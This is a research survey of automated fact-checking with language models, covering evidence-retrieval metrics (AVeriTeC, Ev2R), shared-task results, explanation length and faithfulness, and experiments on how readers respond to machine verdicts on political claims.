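Evidence can also fail to help because of where it appears in the model's input. The researchers placed the evidence within unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, with total lengths from about 1,500 to about 12,000 words. Accuracy was generally lower for longer texts, and lower when the evidence was in the middle than at the beginning or end. The smallest Llama model got 62% on FEVEROUS from the claim alone and 76% with only the evidence added. With the evidence halfway through the text, its accuracy was between 46% and 53%, depending on the length, which is worse than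 with no evidence.

The larger Qwen3 model was much steadier, at 76% to 83% in the same position. Real search results are also usually about the claim's subject, which makes them harder to ignore than an article about llamas, so the experiment does not show exactly how much accuracy a working system loses. But it does give a practical reason to give a model a few good passages, best first, instead of everything a search returns.

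### Matching words: the AVeriTeC score

A test based on Wikipedia can require a program to find particular sentences. On the open web, many pages may establish the same fact, so a test that accepted only the annotators' pages would reject good evidence. The AVeriTeC dataset stores its evidence as questions and answers, and the original AVeriTeC score compares their wording with that of the program's questions and answers in three steps.

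1. Compare each of the program's question-answer pairs, up to ten, with each of the annotators' pairs. The comparison uses METEOR, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1.
2. Match the two sets of pairs one to one so that the total METEOR score is as high as possible. Divide that total by the number of annotators' pairs.
3. If the result is at least 0.25, score the verdict as right or wrong. If it is lower, the claim scores zero whatever the verdict.

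Suppose the annotators wrote three pairs and the program returned two, with match scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The evidence score is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.30, which is high enough for the verdict to count. Irrelevant extra pairs don't lower the score, and repetition can raise it. Adding two copies of each question raised the evidence score of the organisers' own test system by two points.

The organisers compared these evidence scores with human ratings of the same evidence using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the samples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.005 for coverage (how much of the annotators' evidence the program had found) and 0.008 for relevance to the claim, so the score did not predict whether people would find the evidence good.

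One claim concerned a tweet that showed the Indian journalist Ravish Kumar attacking a political party before an election. The program generated three questions, answered two of them with "No answer could be found", and returned the verdict "supported". Its evidence still got one of the highest scores, probably because the annotators had also written "No answer could be found" twice.

The other claim was that foreign journalists in China work in an open and free environment. The program cited a survey in which correspondents reported surveillance, harassment and violence. A human rater gave this evidence the top mark on every scale. Its AVeriTeC score was low because the annotators had used a different fact, that the Communist Party's Propaganda Department sends the media a daily notice of censored topics.

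### Matching facts: Ev2R

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, proposed comparing facts instead of words. A language model splits the program's evidence and the annotators' evidence into atomic facts, each a separate sentence, and decides which facts in one set the other set supports. This gives two scores:

- **Precision** = the program's facts that the annotators' evidence supports ÷ all the program's facts
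- **Recall** = the annotators' facts that the program's evidence supports ÷ all the annotators' facts

The full Ev2R score also uses a smaller model, which reads the claim with the program's evidence and estimates the probability of the correct verdict. The final score is the average of that probability and the F1 score from precision and recall.

A claim about teachers' pay from the 2024 competition passes one measure and fails the other. The claim was that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. The program's evidence repeated those two figures and added two adjustments for inflation. Its wording was close to the annotators'. For example, ten of the twelve words in its first question also appear in theirs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues list this evidence among the highest-scoring samples, although its figures contradict the annotators'. Splitting the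 annotators' evidence into sentences gives five facts to look for:

| Fact in the annotators' evidence | Program's evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| New teachers earned £21,588 in 2010 | £21,500 | No, unless rounding counts |
| New teachers earned £23,720 in 2018 | £22,000 | No |
| Outside London, the 2010 figure was £21,588 | £21,500 | No, unless rounding counts |
| Minimum starting pay would increase by £653 to £816 | Nothing | No |
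| In 2019/20 it would reach £24,373 outside London and £30,480 in inner London | Nothing | No |

Recall is 0 out of 5, or 2 out of 5 if the model accepts £21,500 as a rounded figure. Both scores are below 0.5, the pass mark in the 2025 competition, so the evidence fails. The person who rated this evidence gave it full marks for coverage, so human judgment is not a perfect reference here.

Ev2R matches human judgments much better than word matching does. On the 2024 submissions, its correlation with human ratings of coverage was between 0.22 and 0.34, depending on the language model that compared the facts. Repetition also changed its recall by only 0.1%. But shuffling all the words of the evidence into nonsense lowered recall by only 6%, when it should have collapsed. The language model probably pieced the facts together from the scrambled words, which a human reader could not easily do.

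Ev2R also has trouble with evidence that supports the right verdict using different facts from the annotators'. One claim was that Nigeria receives the fifth-largest amount of money from its citizens abroad. The annotators' source ranked Nigeria seventh and the program's ranked it sixth. Both refute the claim, but the facts don't match when compared. Akhtar and colleagues included the probability of the correct verdict in the full score partly to handle such cases. The competitions left out that probability and used only recall, so the problem remains in their results.

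### Three competitions

The 2024 competition received 21 entries. The winning team, TUDA_MAI, consisted of the four researchers behind DEFAME. Its system ran on GPT-4o and gave the right verdict with evidence that passed for 63% of the claims. That share was 73% for refuted claims but only 19% for conflicting ones and 12% for those without enough evidence. HUMANE came second with 57%, using only open models.

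In 2025, the organisers required open models that ran on a single graphics processor and averaged no more than one minute per claim. The winner, from the Czech Technical University, scored 33.2% and took 54 seconds per claim. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, describe it as a simple two-step system that searched for documents using the claim itself, then used a model to write the questions, answers and verdict together. When the organisers replaced that model with GPT-4o, the score fell to 26.9%, though nobody had adjusted the system for GPT-4o.

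A 2026 edition used claims that combine text and images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that HUMANE won with 54.6%, this time using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Year | Test claims | Evidence measure | Pass mark | Best score | Organisers' baseline | Correlation with human coverage ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
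| 2024 | about 2,200 | Word matching | 0.25 | 63% | 11% | 0.005 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | Ev2R recall | 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 2026 | 352, with images | Ev2R recall, with images compared | 0.3 | 55% | 11% | 0.31 |

Because the claims, the permitted models, the evidence measure and the pass mark all changed, the best scores do not show that fact-checking got worse in 2025 and then recovered.

The 2025 runner-up's results suggest how much the evidence requirement lowers scores. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system gave the right verdict on 69.2% of the development claims, with no requirement for good evidence. On the test claims, where the requirement applied, it scored 27.1%. Harder test claims may explain some of the difference, but the system's evidence covered on average only 43% of the annotators' facts, which is below the pass mark.

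The 2025 systems did worst on claims about numbers, which are common in political argument. They averaged 16% on these and 30% on claims about events. The organisers attribute part of the gap to the move from word matching to Ev2R, which compares facts. Two genuine statistics on the same question often differ, as in the Nigeria example, and Ev2R counts them as a mismatch.

All three competitions were easier than real fact-checking in one respect. The organisers gave entrants a collection of saved web pages for each claim, which included the annotators' sources. They used the annotators' questions and answers to build it. On a sample of 20 claims, searching with only the claim found complete evidence for six, compared with 19 for the organisers' full set of searches.

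Cao and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.50 between two people's ratings of evidence coverage, so a score of 0.31 is closer to human agreement than it first appears. But for evidence from HUMANE, the winner, the automatic measure's correlation with human ratings was only 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, while the annotators' evidence sometimes included the picture from the claim, which the raters often thought unnecessary.

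The 2026 competition results don't rule out that systems reached verdicts from memory either. Only 22 of the 352 test claims dated from after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended. HUMANE scored higher on those claims (73%) than on the older ones (53%), the opposite of what relying on memory would produce, but 22 claims are too few to settle the question.

### Comparing models at each stage

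Another way to evaluate more than the verdict is to judge each stage of a model's work separately. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* does this for 16 models on 400 claims from HoVer and FEVEROUS. A panel of four language models compares two models at a time on how they split up the claim, what evidence they extract from a search result, and how they justify the verdict. The results are combined into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

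Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 66.5%, but came fourth overall with a rating of 1084. OpenAI's o3 came first with a rating of 1320, although its accuracy was slightly lower at 65.0%. Given the gap in their ratings, the panel would be expected to prefer o3's work to Gemini's about 80% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 came second overall with an accuracy of only 55.1%, while Llama 4 Maverick came twelfth with 60.9%.

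These rankings show that good verdicts and good supporting work do not always go together, but the rankings depend on the judges. In a sample of 100 comparisons, the panel agreed with human experts 75% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was rated highly despite being wrong on nearly half the claims, which may mean that language models give high ratings to well-written justifications even when the verdict is wrong.

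The researchers then took the 85 claims that every model had judged correctly and had a language model reverse their meaning. A program that had established the facts should usually judge the reversed claim correctly too, but average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. This suggests that many of the correct verdicts depended on the form of the claim, though some were probably lucky guesses. The fall may also be partly because reversing a claim does not always reverse its label. HoVer's "not supported" label includes claims that the evidence leaves open, and the opposite of such a claim may be unsupported too.

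### Why evidence matters more in politics

Most people would accept a bare verdict about which car a racing driver uses, because few have a stake in it. But a political claim usually has supporters who trust the speaker more than the checker, and they have no reason to accept "false" from a program unless it gives them evidence they can examine. PolitiFact publishes its sources for this reason, but some replies from Grok, the chatbot on X, cite none. A citation that does not support the verdict may be even worse than no citation, because the speaker's allies can use it to dismiss a correct verdict.

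Political claims are also often new, so a model's training data is little help in checking them. If the program misjudges a new claim, readers can discover the mistake only by checking the evidence.

Evidence matters even more for half-truths because the missing fact is often what makes the claim misleading. George Osborne's claim about household income involved four comparisons, two that supported him and two that did not. A program could find only the two favourable ones and still happen to answer "conflicting evidence". Its recall would be 0.5, above the 2026 threshold of 0.3, so the verdict would count as correct. But a reader who followed its sources would find only figures that supported Osborne.

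## Explanations and how long they should be

A program that has found several comparisons of household income still has to show some of them to a reader. It can quote sentences from its sources or write new prose.

### Picking sentences from a fact-check

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to produce explanations for verdicts automatically. It used PolitiFact articles, which average 904 words in its collection and end with a summary of about four sentences, or 89 words. The model received each article without the summary and had to pick four sentences to serve as the summary.

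PolitiFact does not mark which sentences the model should pick, so a program created training examples by searching each article for the four sentences that shared the most word pairs with the summary. A second version learned to pick sentences and predict the verdict together, using some of the same internal calculations for both tasks. Learning both tasks raised macro-F1 on PolitiFact's six ratings only from 0.313 to 0.323.

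The first version's explanations scored slightly higher on shared word pairs, but three annotators who ranked explanations for 40 claims preferred the joint version's, both overall and for covering the important points. Their rankings agreed poorly, however. In another test, pairs of annotators read only an explanation and judged whether the claim was true or false. The table gives the percentage of explanations with each outcome.

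| Explanation | Both right | Both found it insufficient | Both wrong | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's own summary | 40.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 46.8 |
| Picked by the first version | 23.7 | 25.0 | 11.3 | 40.0 |
| Picked by the joint version | 30.0 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 42.5 |

Even PolitiFact's summary led both readers to the right answer only 40% of the time. One reason is probably that the collection leaves out sentences that name the rating. Another is that readers had to call half-true claims either true or false.

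In one example, Marco Rubio claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The first version picked sentences that mostly repeated Rubio's words, including the fragment "Rubio: 'The temporary modifications.'" The joint version included the relevant figure, 699,924 cancelled trials, which is slightly more than half. But neither explanation shows why PolitiFact rated the claim Half True.

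### Writing new text

Picked sentences can't contain invented facts, but they often read badly out of context. Atanasova's thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, includes a method for repairing them, in which a program reorders the sentences, inserts and deletes words, and paraphrases.

Language models now write the whole explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, gave GPT-3.5 claims and evidence from PolitiHop and asked for explanations. People who checked 20 of these explanations found only four without errors. Typical errors were a wrong name, an event the evidence does not mention, and a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

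Kim and colleagues then had several copies of the model criticise each draft. One copy looked for errors with a list of error types, and another without it. The two exchanged feedback until a third copy judged that they agreed, and a fourth revised the draft. This raised the number of error-free explanations to six and cut total errors from 25 to 17. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step before answering had the opposite effect, with one error-free explanation and 42 errors.

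The sample is tiny. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and current models would probably make far fewer of these errors. The study also found that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the explanations had almost no correlation with people's ratings. Its average rating for every method was between 4.7 and 5 out of 5. Researchers still often use language models to judge explanations.

Some newer systems restrict what a model may add when it revises an explanation. *CAAFC (2026)* has a model add missing corrections to a draft but forbids adding facts that don't follow from the reviewer's feedback. This makes the explanation longer but, if the model follows the rule, no less accurate.

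### One sentence or ten

PolitiHop's models rank every sentence in an article by importance, so researchers can vary the length of the explanation. Ostrowski and colleagues tested explanations of one to ten sentences with their best system. Precision and recall here compare the sentences the model chose with those the annotators marked as evidence. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

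| Sentences shown | Test precision | Test recall | Test F1 | Tuning precision | Tuning recall | Tuning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 30.5 | 13.5 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 19.4 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 31.8 |
| 6 | 54.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 23.8 | 60.9 | 32.4 |
| 8 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 50.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 47.3 | 64.1 | 51.0 | 18.9 | 76.4 | 29.1 |

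On the test claims, the annotators had marked about 61% of the first three sentences. For the seventh to tenth sentences, the figure works out at about 36%. Longer explanations therefore contain more of the evidence but also more filler.

The default length of six sentences matches the average annotator's choice and gave the highest F1 on the tuning examples. At about 120 words, or a fifth of the average article, it is also short enough to serve as a summary. The case for exactly six is weak, though, because the tuning F1 stayed between 31.6 and 32.4 for any length from three to seven sentences, and the test F1 was still rising at ten.

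The claim that 20 million Chinese people converted to Islam because the coronavirus spares Muslims shows what a cut-off can do. For simplicity, the two arguments against it, on the video's date and on immunity, can each count as three sentences. Suppose a program ranks the article's sentences like this:

| Rank | Sentence | Argument | Precision so far | Recall so far | Complete arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
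| 1 | Muslims are not immune | Immunity | 100% | 17% | None |
| 2 | The video was on Facebook in May 2019 | Dating | 100% | 33% | None |
| 3 | Both posts appeared before the outbreak | Dating | 100% | 50% | None |
| 4 | The video's title repeats the claim | Neither | 75% | 50% | None |
| 5 | It was on YouTube in November 2019 | Dating | 80% | 67% | Dating |
| 6 | Iran is a focal point of the virus | Immunity | 83% | 83% | Dating |
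| 7 | The article's opening line | Neither | 71% | 83% | Dating |
| 8 | The virus threatens Muslims in prison camps | Immunity | 75% | 100% | Both |

An explanation cut off after three sentences has perfect precision but completes neither argument. It also mentions "both posts" when the reader has seen only one. If all three sentences had covered the dating argument, precision and recall would have been the same, but the reader would have had a complete reason to reject the video. A program that must be brief should therefore finish one argument before starting another, which ranking sentences one by one does not ensure.

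The tuning scores are lower because each tuning example counts only one evidence set. For the same claim, three of the six highest-ranked sentences belong to the dating argument, so precision would be 50%, even though two of the other three belong to a valid second argument.

The reference annotations are also less reliable for longer articles, where annotators agreed less, probably because these articles contain more evidence sets and more hops in each set. All these figures measure agreement with annotators, not how many sentences a reader needs to understand the verdict.

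### Whether readers gain from more text

Few experiments have tested how the length of a fact-check affects readers. *Does Length Matter?* (Tandoc, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this with 374 people in Singapore, who saw a short, medium or long fact-check about COVID-19 vaccines. How much each length reduced belief in the false story depended on how overloaded with information readers felt.

Most other studies compare a bare correction with one that gives a reason. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) showed 2,228 people real and false political headlines. If someone chose to share a false one, an invented user replied with a correction. The simple version said that Snopes had found the headline false, and the detailed version added that the website behind it makes up stories on purpose. The added detail made almost no difference to whether people replied or accepted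 the correction. But the detailed version was only eight words longer, so the experiment hardly tested a full explanation.

*Is Explanation the Cure? (2023)* compared a warning tag with a written explanation. Between the first test and a later one, participants' scores rose by 26% with the tag and 28% with the explanation. The researchers suspect that the length and font size of the explanations discouraged people from reading them. The explanations also came with a stop-sign warning, so what the two groups saw differed less than the comparison suggests.

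Reviews of other experiments disagree about how much a reason helps:

- *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refutations of up to 140 characters worked better than simple retractions in two studies, as did refutations of about 500 characters in another. A text of about ten pages also reduced belief in myths about autism treatment, but it included training in how people misjudge causes, so its length can't explain the result.
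- *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues on false beliefs about the brain. Adding an explanation of about 56 words to "This statement is false" made no difference, even a month later.
- *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason.

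On balance, this evidence favours giving a reason, though a short one may be enough. Much of it concerns health and education, where readers may have less at stake than a politician's supporters do. Nobody seems to have tested the same political fact-check on readers at one, three, six and ten sentences and measured what they believed, whom they trusted and how long they read.

### Fitting an explanation into 280 characters

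Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to posts, limits a note to 280 characters. That is about 45 words, or half the length of PolitiFact's average summary. A note would hold only about two sentences picked as evidence, because PolitiHop's average about 20 words each. With two sentences, the model found only 19% of the marked evidence.

A newly written explanation can fit in more information. A correction of Trump's debate claim about manufacturing jobs could read: "Manufacturing gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, not 700,000. It gained 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. That starting point leaves out recession losses, just as Trump's figure leaves out pandemic losses."

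This takes about 270 characters and includes both figures and the argument for the starting date. It has no room to say which statistics the figures come from, how a different starting date would change them, or how the campaign defended its number. A reader who thinks the starting date is unfair would need those details. A link can supply them, but only to people who follow it. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, found that short corrections reduced belief only slightly and that adding a link to a fact-check made little difference.

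### What fact-checkers ask for

Professionals want much more than 280 characters. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in the summer of 2024. All ten stressed that readers should be able to repeat a check, and they applied much the same standard to automated tools. They wanted to know:

- **The search.** Which sources and search terms the tool used, and why it chose some sources over others. One American journalist wanted to read that a tool had searched all of someone's tweets from the last 12 months and then narrowed them down by certain keywords. A claim-detection tool had instead offered a 20-page academic paper on deep learning.
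- **The evidence.** The exact passage, video frame or moment in a recording that supports the verdict, so that they could check it themselves. They also preferred primary sources such as court documents and official data, whereas automated tools tend to use news articles and Wikipedia.
- **The doubt.** Why the tool is unsure and what information is missing. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a warning that a report's author had often had papers retracted.

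The length of an explanation should also depend on the verdict. The interviewees found plainly false claims easiest to explain, while half-true claims needed more context and longer texts. Some interviewees also publish claims they cannot verify, laying out the evidence so that readers can judge for themselves.

A fixed limit of four sentences, six sentences or 280 characters is too short to explain cherry-picked political claims, which are also the ones that programs most often mislabel. The length could instead depend on how many facts the verdict needs. For example, Osborne's claim about household income needs at least one comparison that supports it and one that does not, while a plainly false quotation may need only the transcript.

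Warren and colleagues conclude that a tool should not sacrifice necessary detail for brevity. This is compatible with the evidence that readers gain little from extra words, because fact-checkers and general readers can both start with the same short summary. One Polish fact-checker's team opens its articles with a short list of arguments, each leading to the rating. If the arguments do not justify the rating, the team revises the article. A tool could also open with such a list and put its searches and sources below it.

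The interviewees also said they explain everything because they can't know how much a reader already knows. A program could instead write several versions. *Same Verdict, Different Readers (2026)* tailors the explanation to the reader but keeps the verdict fixed, and a second model checks each version against the evidence. Versions can use different parts of the evidence if each part is sufficient, but the model rejects any that present a dispute over an estimate as a refutation. This check is especially important for half-truths, because a version written to please the speaker's supporters could easily leave out the unwelcome figures.

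### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Kim and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it agrees with the evidence. Other researchers use the word for an explanation that reflects how the model reached its verdict. An explanation can meet the first definition but not the second. For example, a model might label the jobs claim False because its training data included PolitiFact's False rating, then cite real employment figures that played no part in the verdict.

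*FaithCoT-Bench (2025)* tests models' written reasoning for post-hoc rationalisation, where the model arrives at an answer first and then writes reasons for it, and for spurious reasoning, where steps contradict each other or skip to a conclusion. Neither is easy to spot in fluent prose, and a fluent explanation can persuade readers even when it is wrong.

When a model explains its verdict by picking sentences from the text, researchers can test whether the explanation is faithful by hiding the other sentences and running the model again. If the picked sentences were the real basis for the verdict, the verdict should stay the same. Atanasova's thesis uses this test as a training signal, along with two others: similar inputs should get similar explanations, and the explanation should indicate how confident the model is.

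PolitiHop measures whether a model picks the same sentences as human annotators. A match does not establish that the explanation is faithful, because the model may rely on sentences that no person would pick. The 2020 experiment on PolitiFact articles hints at such a gap, since the model's choices matched the wording of the journalists' summaries less closely when it also had to predict the verdict.

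Written explanations need a different test. *Reasoning or Rationalization? (2026)* uses diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. Researchers can therefore fix one part of an answer and have the model complete the rest. In one experiment, they inserted a wrong verdict and had the model write the justification. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the right one. In 37% the model defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% it invented facts.

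In the reverse test, the researchers gave the model the corrupted justifications and left only the verdict blank. The verdict depended strongly on the quality of the reasoning, so the model does take reasons into account when it has them. But when it worked without interference, it settled on a verdict within the first few rounds and wrote most of the justification afterwards. Most chatbots write from left to right, and many reason at length before answering, so these percentages may not apply to them.

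A program can at least withhold a verdict when it has no supporting passage to show readers. The program that Pavlíček and colleagues tested accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model's reply includes a passage that the model itself labelled as pointing the same way, with a confidence of at least 0.6. Otherwise it answers "not enough information". The rule ensures that every "supported" or "refuted" verdict comes with a passage readers can check, but that passage may not be what led the model to its verdict.

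The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how closely an explanation must match the way the tool works. Some would accept an explanation that readers can follow even if the tool works differently inside. Others worried about a large gap between the two, and the American journalist wondered whether a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Software can largely avoid that last problem by recording the searches it runs and the pages it opens, and showing readers this log instead of the model's account of its own work.

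## What readers do with a machine's verdict

A verdict helps against misinformation only if it changes what people believe, and studies of corrections written by people show how much change is realistic. *Fact-Checking: A Meta-Analysis of What Works and for Whom* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 results on political fact-checks, covering 20,963 people, and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations (Cohen's d). This means the average person who read a fact-check ended up with more accurate beliefs than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was smaller when the fact-check used a truth scale, refuted only part of a claim or dealt with a campaign statement. PolitiFact's checks of half-truths often do all three.

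Results for science and health are similar, though researchers have disagreed about them. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín that estimated the average effect of debunking at 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. In their reply (2025), Chan and Albarracín separate the effect of a correction from the amount of misinformation that persists after it, and estimate the correction effect at 0.39.

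People who hear a falsehood and then its correction usually still believe it more than people who never heard it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect (*Would I lie to you?*). In two experiments with 6,983 people, Chae, Song and Groeling (2026, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*) found that the benefit of a correction had largely disappeared within two weeks, though reminders made it last longer. But Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*) cite experiments in four countries where an improvement was still detectable after two weeks.

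Fact-checks change beliefs more than they change votes or behaviour. During the 2016 US election, fact-checks of Donald Trump's statements changed what both his supporters and non-supporters believed about those statements, but not their feelings towards him or their voting intentions. Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does truth matter to voters?* that participants in that research saw as many accurate Trump statements as false ones, which may have hidden an effect. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* found no detectable drop in the amount of misleading content X users posted after receiving a Community Note.

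Corrections can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checking and two other methods in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, the methods lowered belief in both false and true claims. This matters because people are already too sceptical of true news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 people, who told true from false news fairly well without help but recognised false stories more reliably than true ones. A checker could therefore do the most good by confirming true stories.

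### ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's verdicts help people judge political headlines and decide which to share, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; published in PNAS in December 2024). They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some participants reported whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. Other groups saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, could click to reveal it, or saw a fact-check written by a person.

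The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points. ChatGPT's assessments lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone saw them and by 0.3 points when people could choose whether to see them, but neither change was statistically significant. Human fact-checks also raised discernment in sharing by 9.0 points, while ChatGPT's assessments made almost no difference.

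The model, GPT-3.5, labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false but only three of the true ones as true. The table compares people who had to see its verdicts with the control group. A dash means no significant change.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in belief (points) | Change in sharing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | – | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | – | – |
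| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | – |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False | False | 18 | – | – |

The 18 correct warnings did not significantly change belief. The two significant changes in belief were both harmful and, weighted by number of headlines, account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost. An "unsure" verdict made people more willing to believe and share false headlines, though only two headlines fell into this group.

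The experiment does not show that people trust human checkers more than machines, because the human fact-checks were right every time, while ChatGPT gave a correct, definite verdict on 21 of 40 headlines. The human fact-checks also told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy, and the researchers collected responses to them a year later, at the request of reviewers. Most of the gain from human checks came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines, so it had little chance of matching that gain.

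### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured separately how people judge claims when the model is right and when it is wrong. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, all written by other people from Wikipedia to be hard to judge. Each group of 16 saw a different kind of help. For example, one group read the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and another read a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs.

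People were right about 59% of the claims without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But the model's answer was wrong for 22% of the claims, and the averages don't show how people did on those. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
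|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| Model's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Explanations for and against | 73 | 56 |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many wrote that an explanation seemed convincing because it quoted its sources. They most often caught an error when the explanation contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then listing facts that supported the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the few clues readers have.

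Si and colleagues found that when the model argued both sides, its wrong answers misled readers less, but readers' accuracy fell by 14 points in cases where the model would have been right. Overall, this worked no better than showing readers the paragraphs. The sample was small, and because the claims were not political, readers had little reason to resist a verdict.

### Chatbots that share the reader's politics

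He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested political claims with a much better checker. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search. One searched left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. They instructed each chatbot to express its side's principles. Both began their answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cited a fact-checking site where they could.

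In one experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. They then questioned one chatbot about four of the headlines and the opposite chatbot about the other four, and rated each headline again. In the other experiment, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Assigned chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
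|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline changed people's trust in it about as much as a correct verdict did. The chatbots' politics mattered surprisingly little, and people lowered their trust in false headlines whichever chatbot refuted them. The exception was true headlines that suited the other party. Trust in these rose less when the chatbot confirming them seemed politically distant than when it seemed more moderate, but only in the experiment with assigned chatbots.

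The left-leaning chatbot judged 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, depending on the experiment and whether the headlines were true. These figures probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites that the chatbots could consult. The experiments also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may have come from readers thinking again or guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

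Other studies disagree about whether a reader's politics affects how they respond to a machine:

- Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact-checks still worked when readers knew that AI had been involved, and in some cases Republicans saw less bias in them.
- The University of Colorado (2026) reports a study in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.
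- Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, gave people a false claim about gun control and an automated correction. Existing beliefs limited the correction's effect, but less so when the researchers described the checker as 97% accurate.

On balance, readers do not dismiss a verdict just because a machine produced it. That makes the machine's errors more important.

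### When a checker does more good than harm

The results from He and colleagues make it possible to estimate when a checker leaves readers better informed. A rise in trust counts as a gain if the claim is true and as a loss if it is false, and a fall in trust counts the other way round. The calculation uses the changes from assigned chatbots and makes four assumptions:

- Readers respond to each verdict as strongly as the participants did.
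- The checker always answers "true" or "false".
- Misplaced trust and misplaced doubt are equally bad.
- A claim without a verdict leaves readers' trust unchanged.

Suppose readers see T true claims and F false ones. The checker wrongly calls a share *a* of the true claims false, and a share *b* of the false claims true. The total gain, in points of trust, is:

Gain = T × [0.93 × (1 − a) − 0.96 × a] + F × [0.78 × (1 − b) − 0.45 × b]

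The bracket for true claims is positive when *a* is below 49%, and the bracket for false claims is positive when *b* is below 63%. By this measure, even a mediocre checker helps if it gives a verdict on every claim.

Many tools do not. A warning label or a corrective note appears only when the checker thinks something is false, so true claims get no boost. The gain is then:

Gain = F × 0.78 × (1 − b) − T × 0.96 × a

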